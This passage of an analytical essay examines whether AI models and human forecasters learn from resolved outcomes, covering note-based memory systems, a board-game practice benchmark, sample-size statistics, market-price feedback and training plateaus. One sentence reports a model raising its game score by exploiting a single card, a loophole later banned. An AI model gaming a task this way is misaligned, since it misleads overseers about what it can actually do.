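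Reflexion, one of the other methods tested, is an older approach in which the model writes a lesson after each result. It did not improve GPT-5-mini's performance on Prophet Arena, even though the model had the same outcomes to learn from. Seeing results and writing about them is evidently not enough. Sorting lessons by type of question and revising them together seems to matter more.

The lessons carried over to later periods. On six further weeks of FutureX questions, memory improved GPT-5-mini's average score from 0.227 to 0.196. The weekly gain varied between 0.015 and 0.059, with no clear trend as more weeks of outcomes accumulated. When the researchers stopped updating the notes and used them on later weeks, the notes usually still helped.

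Notes written by GPT-5-mini also improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's forecasts, and vice versa. This suggests that the notes contain general advice rather than corrections for one model's particular errors. Both are fairly small models from 2025, so much of the advice may be redundant for a newer model.

*ForeDreamer* (2026) describes a system with two agents, both of which learn from practice forecasts on resolved questions. One agent searches and forecasts with the help of a bank of short written lessons. The other summarizes the evidence in the search results, using written procedures and small programs. After a practice forecast, a model proposes a change to the lessons or to the procedures and programs. The system keeps a change to the lessons only if it improves the score on a small set of resolved questions.

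The researchers also let the system improve only one part at a time, which shows how much the lessons contribute. The Brier scores in this table are for Prophet Arena, and the accuracy figures are for FutureX. The version without memory reads the search results directly.

| What the system improves | Qwen3.5-Flash, Brier | Qwen3.5-Flash, accuracy | GPT-5.4-Nano, Brier | GPT-5.4-Nano, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
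| Nothing (no memory) | 0.206 | 33.0% | 0.208 | 27.7% |
| Lessons only | 0.166 | 38.9% | 0.210 | 27.7% |
| Evidence processing only | 0.177 | 33.5% | 0.207 | 34.0% |
| Both | 0.147 | 41.1% | 0.184 | 38.8% |

Lessons alone accounted for about two-thirds of Qwen3.5-Flash's total improvement but none of GPT-5.4-Nano's. On FutureX, GPT-5.4-Nano gained most from processing evidence better. That is also a skill, and the system developed it using resolved questions, but doing so is more like improving a scaffold than learning how the world works.

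ForeDreamer's gains are probably overstated. After the system finished learning, the researchers ran its five best versions on the test questions and reported the best result. With fewer than 200 FutureX test questions, picking the best of five could easily add a couple of percentage points by chance. The researchers also split the questions at random rather than by date, so a lesson from November could help with an earlier question from June. The results therefore can't show whether the lessons work in later periods.

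A handful of resolved questions can't reliably show which lesson is right, though checking each new lesson against them is sensible in principle. ForeDreamer had only five such questions for each Prophet Arena category and 20 for FutureX. Chang, Du and colleagues considered a similar check and found it unreliable. They set aside a fifth of one week's questions and used them to compare notes that the model had revised once, twice or three times. The notes revised once scored best (0.142) but did worst the following week (0.240), when the notes revised twice scored 0.209.

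### Practice at a board game

When a model fails to learn from world events, either it is bad at learning from notes or there is little to learn from the events. A game with clear rules and quick feedback helps to distinguish these explanations. The research organisation Epoch AI uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. Each playthrough has 21 possible objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. Models play repeatedly and keep notes, and because only the last few playthroughs count, they can experiment in the earlier ones.

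Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported little evidence that models learned over 10 or 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept making serious tactical mistakes and tried few of the card decks. A strategy guide from an experienced player raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more. The models were therefore bad at using good advice as well as at finding good strategies themselves.

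Epoch AI then began measuring learning more carefully. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* subtracts a model's best score in a run of two playthroughs from the better of its last two scores in a separate run of ten. FutureSim lacks this kind of comparison, in which both runs use the same model and rules, so a stronger base model can't explain the difference.

In July the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three. By December, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were improving substantially over ten playthroughs, according to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*.

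The human comparison comes from 13 people, and Epoch AI measured their learning differently, by comparing each person's final scores with their first two. The participants knew that the early playthroughs didn't count, so some may not have tried for a high score in them, which would exaggerate their improvement. Even so, the change in the models since July is large.

Better note-taking seems to be part of the reason. An outside audit of the July version found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI has since seen more capable models take better notes and learn more. GPT-5.5, the best model in FutureSim, was among the models that didn't improve at the game in July. A newer model might better distinguish facts from guesses in its notes, so FutureSim's discouraging forecasting results may already be out of date.

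Agents can also improve with quick feedback on other kinds of tasks. Doubao (2026) reports gains on many of the 134 tasks in EdgeBench, where agents work for 12 to 72 hours and can submit repeated attempts. But its graphs plot the best score so far, which can't fall, so some of the rise could come from making more attempts alone.

The game results show that the newest models can turn experience into notes that improve their later performance, but not that world events will provide useful experience. A player who loses can try a different deck the same afternoon, under the same rules, and see whether it works better. A forecaster can't rerun an election with one factor changed, and may wait months for the next one, in a country where different factors affect the result.

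The game also rewards discoveries that have no equivalent in forecasting. GPT-6 Astra's score jumped when it found that it could avoid much of the game's difficulty by exploiting a single card, which Epoch AI has since banned. A trick like this works every time, but a forecaster who has learned that incumbents usually survive confidence votes, for example, will still sometimes be wrong.

Forecasting questions that come up every week, such as those about app rankings, are the most like a game, and we expect stored lessons to help most with them. A question about Nepal's next prime minister comes up much less often. Notes from other questions might remind the agent to check the polls or to be less confident, but it can't learn much about Nepal from them.

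## How few resolved questions there are, and how late they come

People who expect practice to improve forecasting and people who doubt it disagree first about how much a forecaster can learn from an outcome. A single yes or no is weak evidence of whether a probability was right, and for many important questions it comes months or years after the forecast.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a certain kind of event happens 80% of the time or 70% of the time. A yes is only slightly likelier at the higher rate, so each yes multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 8/7, or about 1.14. Each no multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 1.5. If the true rate is 80%, the logarithm of the odds grows per outcome by an average of

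0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.0257

To move from even odds to 20 to 1, the analyst needs this total to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 116 outcomes on average. Even then, about one in nine sets of 116 outcomes would favour 70% by chance.

Larger errors show up much sooner. If events that a forecaster calls 90% likely happen only 70% of the time, about 20 outcomes are enough to favour 70% over 90% at the same odds. This helps explain why people in the laboratory corrected their overconfidence after one round of feedback.

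Overconfidence can affect forecasts on any subject, so every resolved question provides evidence about it. But knowledge of a particular kind of event has to come from events of that kind, and there may be very few. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this sparsity in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, and give the example of US presidential elections, held every four years. At that rate, 116 outcomes would take 464 years. Elections in other countries add to the sample only to the extent that they work similarly.

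### How many questions it takes to see improvement

Forecasters also need many outcomes to find out whether they have improved. Suppose a researcher compares two forecasters on the same questions and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there. If d is the true difference in average Brier score and s is the standard deviation of the score differences on single questions, the number of questions needed is

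n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

If s is 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 780 questions. Comparing one person's scores in two periods is much harder because each period has different questions, and some are easier than others. Each period then needs twice as many questions as the formula gives, with s now the standard deviation of single scores. If that is 0.25, detecting a gain of 0.01 takes about 9,800 questions in each period.

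| Gain in Brier score | Two forecasters, same questions | One forecaster, questions in each of two periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 780 | 9,800 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 2,450 |
| 0.04 | 50 | 610 |

The middle row is about the size of the benefit from the Good Judgment Project's training module in its first year, when converted to this scale.

Both standard deviations are assumed, but plausible. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard deviation due to chance of the difference between their average scores over N questions is at most δ/√N. The figure of 0.1 therefore suits forecasters who are typically ten percentage points apart. If they were 20 points apart, they would need four times as many questions. The figure of 0.25 is close to the standard deviation for a well-calibrated forecaster who always says 80%,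 since she scores 0.04 four times in five and 0.64 the rest of the time.

Someone who answered 150 questions a year would need about 65 years in each period to detect a gain of 0.01. Comparing her scores with other people's on the same questions would cut this to about ten years if the differences had a standard deviation of 0.1, but those people might be improving too.

Researchers can make up for the small number of resolved questions by pooling results from hundreds of forecasters, but an individual can't. If she starts using base rates in January, she can't reliably tell from her December scores whether it helped. An experiment with many people is a better guide, which is a practical reason to prefer instruction to working everything out from one's own record.

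MacKay took part in a contest to predict the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup with colleagues in the mathematics department at York. He won by 0.002 points over someone who had submitted the bookmakers' odds. He concludes that he was probably lucky, and suggests that a winner needs a lead of more than about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster. He calculates that someone who says 60% for events with a true chance of 50% has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

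Comparisons between models have the same problem. Afifi and colleagues report that their trained model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. If the score differences had a standard deviation of 0.1, reliably detecting a gap that small would take almost 20,000 questions. The result is good evidence that a much cheaper model can come close to Claude Opus 4.5, but it doesn't show which of them forecasts better.

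### When one event decides many questions

These calculations treat the questions as independent, but one event can determine the answers to many of them. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the 2024 US presidential election. A forecaster writing that September about American policy in 2025 would have had to allow for either winner in many of their forecasts.

Suppose 100 policies each have a 90% chance of being enacted if one candidate wins and a 10% chance if the other does, and the election is a toss-up. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A gambler assumes the first candidate will win and says 90% every time. The gambler's expected score is 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 if not, for an average of 0.41. The gambler is a much worse forecaster but has an even chance of scoring far better on the 100 questions. A model trained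 on those questions would also get much the same lesson 100 times, because the outcomes depend mostly on one election.

Weaker links between questions also increase the number needed. If questions come in groups of ten and the score differences within each group have a correlation of 0.2, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Detecting a score difference of 0.01 between two forecasters then takes about 2,200 questions instead of 780. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. They add that the forecast dates have to change as well as the resolution dates, because otherwise the same election could still be undecided in every test.

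### Whether models can learn from such noisy rewards

Each problem in Levy's arithmetic experiment had an answer between 25 and 75, which served as the hidden percentage chance of a yes. He compared three models, one trained on random yes-or-no outcomes drawn with that chance, one trained on the true answers, and one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

The version trained on true answers got about 75% of the problems right, and the version rewarded only for format got about 67.5%. The version trained on random outcomes averaged about 65% over several runs with different random draws, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. These results suggest that the model learned little or nothing from 512 noisy examples. Levy goes further and concludes that noisy feedback usually did harm, but the difference between 65% and 67.5% is too small to show that.

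The test was demanding in that it counted only exact answers as right. Saying 58 when the answer was 60 would have added just 0.0004 to a model's expected squared error. A model can hardly learn so small a difference from noisy outcomes, and the difference wouldn't matter much in forecasting.

Levy also trained models on the real outcomes of questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus. The models could look up versions of Wikipedia articles from before the forecast date. They ended up answering 50% to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Levy blamed noise in the outcomes.

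In October 2026, Levy added a note saying that a flaw in the training weakened these results. He had divided rewards by their standard deviation, the step that makes forecasting models overconfident. This could well have distorted the arithmetic experiment. It is a less obvious explanation for why the forecasts moved to 50%, because the division usually pushes them towards 0% or 100%. The models may instead have found too little in Wikipedia to justify any other answer.

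Bereket and Leskovec showed that models can learn accurate probabilities from single random outcomes once the division is removed. Their simulation made this fairly easy by providing about 500 outcomes for each probability the model had to learn. Their gene experiment is closer to real forecasting because they tested the model on genes whose results it had not seen in training. The model was still well calibrated. Noise doesn't prevent learning, but a model needs many examples that have something in common, and Levy's 512 were probably too few.

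Getting more outcomes sooner doesn't guarantee better forecasts. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how much faster a rewritten program would run on a graphics processor. The model gave probabilities for eight ranges of speed, which could be checked by running the program. The reward that most improved calibration cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.441 to about 0.335, but the typical error in the predicted speed grew from 0.643 to about 0.77 times the speed of the original program.

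Errors grew both under that reward, which gave no credit for a near miss, and under another that did, so the lack of credit may not explain them. The outcomes were quick to measure and much less random than elections, yet the model's stated confidence improved more than its predictions of the size of the result.

### Writing more questions from the news

The most direct remedy for a shortage of questions is to write more. Researchers can do this cheaply using a language model and news articles, as Chandak and colleagues did for OpenForecaster, but the questions are often flawed.

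*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that wrote 1,499 questions and resolved them automatically. Professional forecasters reviewed 149 of them, accepting about three-quarters and rejecting 8% outright as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The system annulled five of the 1,499 (0.3%), but a manual check suggested that about 3.9% needed annulling (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 8.4%). The check also found two questions that the system had resolved incorrectly.

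A few wrong answers matter most for confident forecasts. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for another automatic method. At 5%, events that happen 99% of the time would appear to happen only 94% of the time, and a model trained on those answers would learn to be underconfident.

Questions written after the event have a further bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one set of such questions, Paleka and colleagues found one asking whether someone would discover a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. They judged more than 90% of the questions in the set to be too specific in this way, and even weak classifiers got over 80% of its yes-or-no questions right.

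Question sets written from news articles also leave out some questions that people would have asked before the event. If a company closes in the first quarter, few later articles will mention it, so a model is unlikely to write a question about its third-quarter revenue. A forecaster could reasonably have asked that question a year earlier, and the answer would have been zero. Writing questions before the event avoids both biases but means waiting for the answers.

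The supply of usable past questions also shrinks with each new model. If a model's training data contains an outcome, the model can give the answer without searching for evidence or reasoning, so forecasting practice has to use events from after its knowledge cutoff. An older model leaves more usable questions, but Lee and colleagues point out that it is also weaker and has less information about recent events. With a new model, all the questions may come from a few months. If those months fall in an economic boom, the model may learn to predict growth and then do badly in a recession.

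Lee and colleagues also suggest using older events that models recall poorly, such as which of two items came out ahead in some comparison. This is reasonable, but it needs a good test of what the model has retained, because a model that can't produce an outcome when prompted may still have learned enough in training to favor the correct answer.

### Several forecasts of the same event

Having the model forecast the same outcome on several dates also gets more from each outcome, and this accounted for much of AlphaBet's improvement. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,338 training events into 5,325 dated forecasts this way. To keep long-running events from dominating the training, it set the number of dates for each event to roughly the square root of the number of days available, with a minimum of three and a maximum of ten.

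However, forecasts of one election made on four dates share one outcome. If an unlikely candidate wins, training will reward the model for overrating that candidate on all four dates. Extra dates can help a model learn how to interpret the evidence available at different times, but they add little information about how often unlikely candidates win. Ye and colleagues therefore resampled whole events when calculating confidence intervals for their analysis of forecasts over time. Treating every dated forecast as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were.

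### Practising on past questions

People can also practise on past events if they don't remember what happened. The website Pastcasting offers resolved questions from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Users forecast each question as of a date before it resolved, with a search engine meant to return only pages from before that date. After giving a probability, they immediately see the outcome and a score relative to the crowd's forecast at the time. They can skip questions they already know the answer to.

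This removes the wait, but users still have to look for evidence and find base rates, as they would for a live question. At ten minutes a question, they could see 116 outcomes in about 19 hours of work.

People who practise on past questions can't forget what has happened since. Someone who forecasts 2020 travel from the viewpoint of late 2019 knows about the pandemic even if she has never seen the question. One Pastcasting user described knowing that something had happened but misjudging whether it came before the deadline. People are also most likely to remember the most important events, so if they skip familiar questions, they practise mainly on obscure ones.

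Leakage affects people as well as models. Another user found that the descriptions of 2 of 30 questions gave away the outcome. The site checks older versions of pages in the Internet Archive to avoid later edits, but this is slow, and some users skip it.

There seems to be no trial of whether people who practise this way forecast live questions better. One would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly split volunteers into two groups and have both spend 20 hours forecasting the same past questions. One group would see each outcome right after forecasting it, and the other would see none until the study ended. After the practice, both groups would forecast the same live questions. The past questions would have to be obscure, so that the second group didn't already know the answers. Because the events would be over, that group would be unlikely to learn the outcomes from the news,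 as they might with current events.

### Market prices as early feedback

A market price is available long before the outcome and contains much less noise. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. As an estimate of that chance, a single outcome, scored as 0 or 1, has an average squared error of 0.21. A market price that is five points off has a squared error of only 0.0025. Getting that close with outcomes would require averaging 84 similar events. But averaging more outcomes keeps improving the estimate, while averaging more prices won't remove an error that is always in the same direction.

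Lee and colleagues therefore recommend training on market prices for events with few close parallels and on outcomes for events with many. A model trained only on prices also has little chance of beating the market, since any disagreement with the market lowers its reward. Danny Halawi and colleagues had earlier combined the two by accepting forecasts up to 15 points from the market price in the direction of the outcome. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, they accepted any forecast from 60% to 75%.

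When Levy trained on market prices alone, his smallest model's average penalty for disagreeing with the market fell from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two larger versions of the model reached similar penalties, and Levy thinks the short news summaries they read limited them. When he supplied longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the trained models did.

Levy found the exact market price, or one close to it, in 8 of the 1,024 summaries. He calculates that this leak could change the gap between two models by at most 0.04, which is too little to explain the lead over Claude. A bigger limitation is that he didn't separate the training and test questions by date, so the trained models could have learned something from other markets' prices about the period the test questions cover.

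Before a question resolves, its later prices can provide feedback on earlier forecasts. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question asked in December about whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight by June. An initial test in February will change the odds. Suppose the test has a 50% chance of succeeding, and the flight has a 90% chance if the test succeeds and a 40% chance if it fails. The right forecast in December is then 65%.

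The average squared difference between the 65% forecast and the final outcome is 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. An accurate price in March would be either 90% or 40%, each 25 points from the forecast, so the squared difference would be about 0.06. Using the March price therefore removes almost three-quarters of the noise, and the forecaster doesn't have to wait for the flight. This works only if the market reacts correctly to the test. If traders overreact to a success, anyone who learns from their prices will learn to overreact too.

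For questions with no market, Lee and colleagues suggest using a model's own later forecast, made with more information, in place of the outcome. This would allow feedback on questions that never resolve clearly, such as whether ChatGPT was good for English teaching. It is also the riskiest substitute, because if the model holds the same mistaken belief both times, the later forecast would seem to confirm the earlier one.

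### Consistency checks

Some forecasting errors can be found without knowing the outcome. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a candidate will win and a 55% chance that the same candidate won't, the two add up to 115%, so at least one must be wrong by 7.5 points or more. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies this idea to models. Its ten rules include checks that a model gives the same probability when a question is reworded, and that it doesn't rate an event as more likely than something that must follow from it.

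These checks are easy to run and work for events decades away, for which no other feedback exists. But a consistent forecaster can still be useless. Someone who gives 50% to every yes-or-no question and to its opposite passes the simplest check, and a model rewarded only for consistency could learn to do the same. Consistency checks are therefore better for finding mistakes than for rewarding forecasts, unless the reward also includes outcomes or prices.

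### From short questions to long ones

Learning from long-range forecasts is very slow. Someone who made hundreds of five-year forecasts today would have to wait five years for the results, and could complete only six such rounds in a 30-year career. Many of the forecasts in each round would also be wrong for the same reason, such as a war or a recession. The easiest remedy is to practise on questions that resolve within days and hope that the skill carries over to longer ones.

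Most predictions are short-range, even on PredictionBook, a site that welcomes long-range ones. Of 47,548 predictions there, 36,248 were for less than a year ahead and only 1,369 for more than five years. The long-range ones scored better, at 0.140 compared with 0.162 (lower is better), probably because their questions were easier for reasons unrelated to how far ahead they looked. For instance, more of them may have been about unlikely events that then didn't happen.

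Following the same questions over time gives a fairer comparison. In Forecast-Dojo, the average score of models with search tools improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, on the 0 to 2 scale. Market prices improved much more, from 0.597 to 0.438. Models without tools stayed at around 0.77, so the improvement with tools came from newer information. Forecasting early, without that information, is a different task from reading the latest reports correctly.

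PredictionBook data also suggest that calibration may not transfer fully from short-term questions to long-term ones. Users overestimated how often things would happen, and the error grew with the time until the event. A simple correction fitted to half the data lowers an 80% forecast to 74% for events less than a year away, but to 58% for events more than five years away. Someone who had learned only the first correction would still be far too confident that distant events would happen. These figures are rough because the corrections for longer periods didn't work especially well on the other half of the data.

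Transfer from short forecasts to long ones has not been clearly tested in models either. The extra forecast dates in AlphaBet's training helped most with forecasts more than two weeks ahead, but the training included early dates as well as late ones. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports that training improved forecasts in an environment with 500 American stocks and eight horizons, from one trading day to 126 (about six months). The model practised on long forecasts too, so this doesn't show that practice on short ones alone would have been enough.

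Stocks would be good for this test. Researchers could train one copy of a model only on forecasts of up to a week and another on all eight horizons, then compare both with the original model on six-month forecasts. They would still need several years of test data, because a year contains only two six-month periods that don't overlap, and in each period all 500 stocks are exposed to the same rise or fall in the market.

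Training order can also limit models to short horizons. If the questions come in random order, a model may learn who won an election before it practises forecasting the primaries. Date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the model then learns May's outcomes before it practises on June's questions, so it practises forecasting only the near future.

### The questions that resolve first

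Forecasters who want quick feedback might look at whichever of their questions have already resolved, including long-term ones. This can badly mislead them, because a question about whether something will happen before 2036 can resolve before the deadline only if the answer is yes.

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions about whether an event will happen within ten years, and correctly gives each event a 30% chance. If the chance is spread evenly over the decade, three or four of the events will happen in the first year, and none of the other questions will have resolved. After a year, then, all her resolved questions will be about events that happened, though she gave each only a 30% chance. If she raises her forecasts in response, she will make them worse.

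The same bias can affect yearly tournaments. A question can resolve as soon as the event happens, but if the event doesn't happen, the question often stays open until the end of the year. Forecasters who learn from early results may therefore come to expect too much change.

Paleka and colleagues found that some question sets for testing models give away answers because they include only questions that have already resolved. One set included a question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved already only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early in this way. In another set, at least 10% were trivial to answer for a forecaster who knew they had resolved by August 2024.

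One recommendation is to keep only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. People reviewing their own forecasts can do the same by grouping questions by deadline and waiting until the deadline passes before scoring any of them. This keeps the record unbiased, but they lose the early feedback from questions that resolve before the deadline.

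## Where improvement levels off, and why

*FutureWorld* trains models each day on the previous day's results, and is meant as a step towards agents that "continually improve". Sceptics expect models to improve early and then level off, as people did after their first calibration graph. The two sides also disagree about how much models learn from each outcome.

A plateau doesn't settle the argument, because scores can stop improving for several reasons.

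| Why the score has stopped improving | How to recognise it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration is already good, and discrimination isn't improving | Rescaling the forecasts using past results no longer helps | Better information, or better sorting of cases |
| Nobody could do better with the available information | Very different forecasters give nearly the same probabilities | New information |
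| The remaining errors are too small for feedback to reveal | Improvement resumes with more outcomes, or less noisy ones | More questions |
| The forecaster has stopped trying new approaches | Repeated attempts at a question look alike, and a new method helps with the same questions and news | A different method or reward |

Good calibration partly explains a plateau, because the easiest gains have already been made, but it doesn't explain why discrimination isn't improving.

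### When only discrimination is left

The forecaster who said 90% for events that happen 70% of the time lowered their expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21 by moving to 70%. No other single probability would score better, so the expected score can fall further only if the forecaster finds better information or gets better at separating likelier events from less likely ones. Suppose half the events happen at a rate d above 70% and the other half at a rate d below it. Forecasting each group at its own rate lowers the expected score by d². The reduction is 0.04 if the rates are 90% and 50%, but only 0.01 if they are 80% and 60%.

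Much of what models gain from training is also better calibration, which can improve only until their probabilities match how often events happen. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 resolved questions and tested it on 965 others. With squared error as the reward, the Brier score improved from 0.186 to 0.165, and the average calibration gap roughly halved, from 0.110 to 0.057. Discrimination improved much less. Given a pair of events of which only one happened, the model gave that one the higher probability 72.5% of the time before training and 75.1% after. Three repeat runs averaged 74.0%.

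They also used a statistical model to divide the improvement into changes in bias, noise and information. Bias means probabilities that are too high or too low overall, noise is variation unrelated to what happens, and information is variation that tracks what happens. Reducing bias accounted for about 58% of the estimated improvement, and better information for 37%. With a logarithmic reward, the figures were 61% and 13%.

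A model can correct an overall bias only once. Only 27% of the training questions resolved yes, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the base model did. Learning that most of the things people ask about don't happen helps a model, but after that, another thousand "no" answers add little. Any further improvement has to come from the information part.

### Errors too small to notice

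Smaller distinctions are worth less and harder to learn. Suppose a forecaster suspects that two kinds of event happen at different rates and wants an 80% chance of confirming it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The table shows roughly how many outcomes this takes, split equally between the two kinds.

| True rates | Gain in Brier score | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 0.04 | 35 |
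| 80% and 60% | 0.01 | 160 |
| 75% and 65% | 0.0025 | 650 |

Someone who forecasts 150 such events a year could confirm the largest difference in about three months, the middle one in about a year, and the smallest in more than four years. On a graph, this slowing would look like a plateau, although the forecaster would still be learning. These estimates assume that the forecaster already suspects the right distinction, which is often harder than confirming it.

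If this is the only obstacle, training on more resolved questions can keep improving a forecaster, but ever more slowly.

### Published training curves

The published training runs don't flatten at any common size.

| Training run | Base model | Training questions | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | Qwen2.5, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | 512, scored against market prices | Flat |
| *FutureWorld* | Three models, 3 to 8 billion parameters | About 2,600 | Generally improving |
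| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | Still improving |
| Thinking Machines (Mantic's model) | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 | Flat |
| Chandak and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Up to about 50,000 | Still improving |
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 10,000, then 110,000 | Improving slowly |

Among the runs trained on outcomes, Mantic's shows the clearest plateau. Its score improved by seven points, which is like raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 65% to 69%. Mantic kept training, but the score did not improve further.

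That plateau may have come from running out of new questions. A set of 10,000 questions lasts about 156 steps in batches of 64, and after that a model can only repeat old ones. Repeated questions led the DeepSeek model to memorise outcomes, although OpenForecaster still improved over five passes through its questions. Training Mantic's model on 10,000 new questions would show whether the model or the question set limited its improvement.

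The best evidence that more questions help comes from Chandak and colleagues, who trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on question sets of different sizes and compared the best version from each. Accuracy and the probability score were both still rising at the largest size. However, this model had never had reinforcement learning before, so some of its total accuracy gain of 25 percentage points may have come from learning to reason through a problem at all. A model that already reasons well might level off sooner.

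A weak start also helps explain the steady improvement in *Future-as-Label*. On Metaculus questions, Qwen3-32B began with a Brier score of 0.247, barely better than always saying 50%, and an average calibration gap of 0.22. That gap adds at least 0.047 to the score, so rescaling the model's probabilities with a good formula might have lowered the score to about 0.20 without any training. After 160 training steps, the score was 0.179. The curve shows that 5,120 questions didn't exhaust the gains available to a badly calibrated model, but we can infer little from it about a well-calibrated one.

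In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, training on 110,000 questions instead of 10,000 improved the score only from 0.199 to 0.190, even with seven forecasts combined. The two models' 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.187 to 0.211 and 0.178 to 0.203). The benefit of adding questions seems to have fallen sharply, although the extra questions were machine-written and may have been less useful than real ones for forecasting Polymarket questions.

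*FutureWorld* is the most direct test of continual improvement because its models learned from live questions. They trained for only eight days, on up to 500 questions a day. About a third of those questions had no available answer by the following evening. The researchers then tested each day's saved version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, and calibration error gradually fell.

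Eight days is too short to reveal a plateau. Some of the improvement may also come from fresh information, because the questions include daily series such as the highest temperature in Dallas. A model that has just learned last week's temperatures has an advantage even if it is no better at forecasting. Continual training could be valuable just for keeping a model's knowledge up to date. To test for lasting skill, the researchers could stop training one copy and see whether its lead over the original model lasts for several months.

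### What has raised the level

Better information has made the clearest difference. When trained without Mantic's research summaries and forecasting tools, gpt-oss-120b never reached the score it had with them before any training. But Chandak and colleagues found that adding article excerpts stopped improving accuracy after about five, both for a small model and for one 15 times its size.

AlphaBet also reached a higher level by searching during training and forecasting each event on several dates. Letting it carry notes from one date to the next didn't help. The version with notes scored 0.630 and the version without scored 0.626 (on the 0 to 2 scale). Ye and colleagues suggest this is because training scored each date separately, so a note that helped a later forecast earned no reward.

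Changing the reward has helped in some cases, such as the extra point for correct answers in OpenForecaster's training. Turtel and colleagues compared five proper scoring rules, which penalise errors differently. Four produced Brier scores between 0.165 and 0.168, and the fifth, which concentrates on forecasts near 50%, produced 0.173. When they repeated the training three times with the two most common rewards, scores ranged from 0.164 to 0.167 with the logarithmic rule and from 0.164 to 0.168 with squared error. Choosing between those two is therefore unlikely to get a model past a plateau.

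The evidence on whether a stronger starting point helps is mixed. Chandak and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model, Grok-3-Mini, on 10,000 questions, then gave it the usual forecasting training. The resulting model was more accurate and much better calibrated than OpenForecaster, but its overall probability score was slightly worse. This suggests that its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

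In Levy's experiment, models of all three sizes levelled off at similar penalties for disagreeing with market prices. Levy blames the short news summaries. For example, one market was on whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break. A summary wrongly stated that this market had already resolved yes, and the trained model answered 100% while the market price was below 1%.

The scoring method may also explain why improvement levels off. Levy's penalty doesn't fall to zero even when a model matches the market price exactly. At a price of 10%, for example, an exact match still has a penalty of 0.33. Some of the models may have levelled off because their forecasts were already close to the market prices they were trained to match.

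### How predictable the events are

Chandak and colleagues accept that there is a limit to how predictable social systems are, but say we don't yet know where it is. Forecasting results can only put bounds on it. Luck aside, a good score shows that events were at least that predictable, but a bad score doesn't show that they were unpredictable, because another forecaster might have done better.

Today's trained models have not yet reached the best achievable accuracy, because market prices are still more accurate. Polymarket's prices were much more accurate than the trained DeepSeek model's forecasts, and AlphaBet typically gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the market gave it, up from about half before training. The unpredictability of the events can't explain these gaps, because the markets priced the same events. A lack of information might explain them, since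 traders may know things that aren't in a news archive.

Improvement can also continue past the market's accuracy. When Polymarket's price was between 40% and 60%, the trained DeepSeek model's simulated bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied (95% confidence interval 8.0 to 15.7). If the market price is 50% and the true chance is 62%, a forecast of 62% has an expected Brier score of about 0.236, compared with the market's 0.25. The researchers looked at several price ranges, which makes a lucky result somewhat more likely, but this interval is well above zero. When prices were near 0% or 100%, the model's bets did no better than chance.

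A model that matches the best humans may still have room to improve. Suppose two forecasters have the same Brier score, but on one question one says 60% and the other says 80%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while a forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. If it doesn't happen, their errors average 0.50, and the error for 70% is 0.49. Either way, the average forecast does better by 0.01. When two equally good forecasters disagree, the average of their forecasts would therefore beat them both, so they can't both be at the limit.

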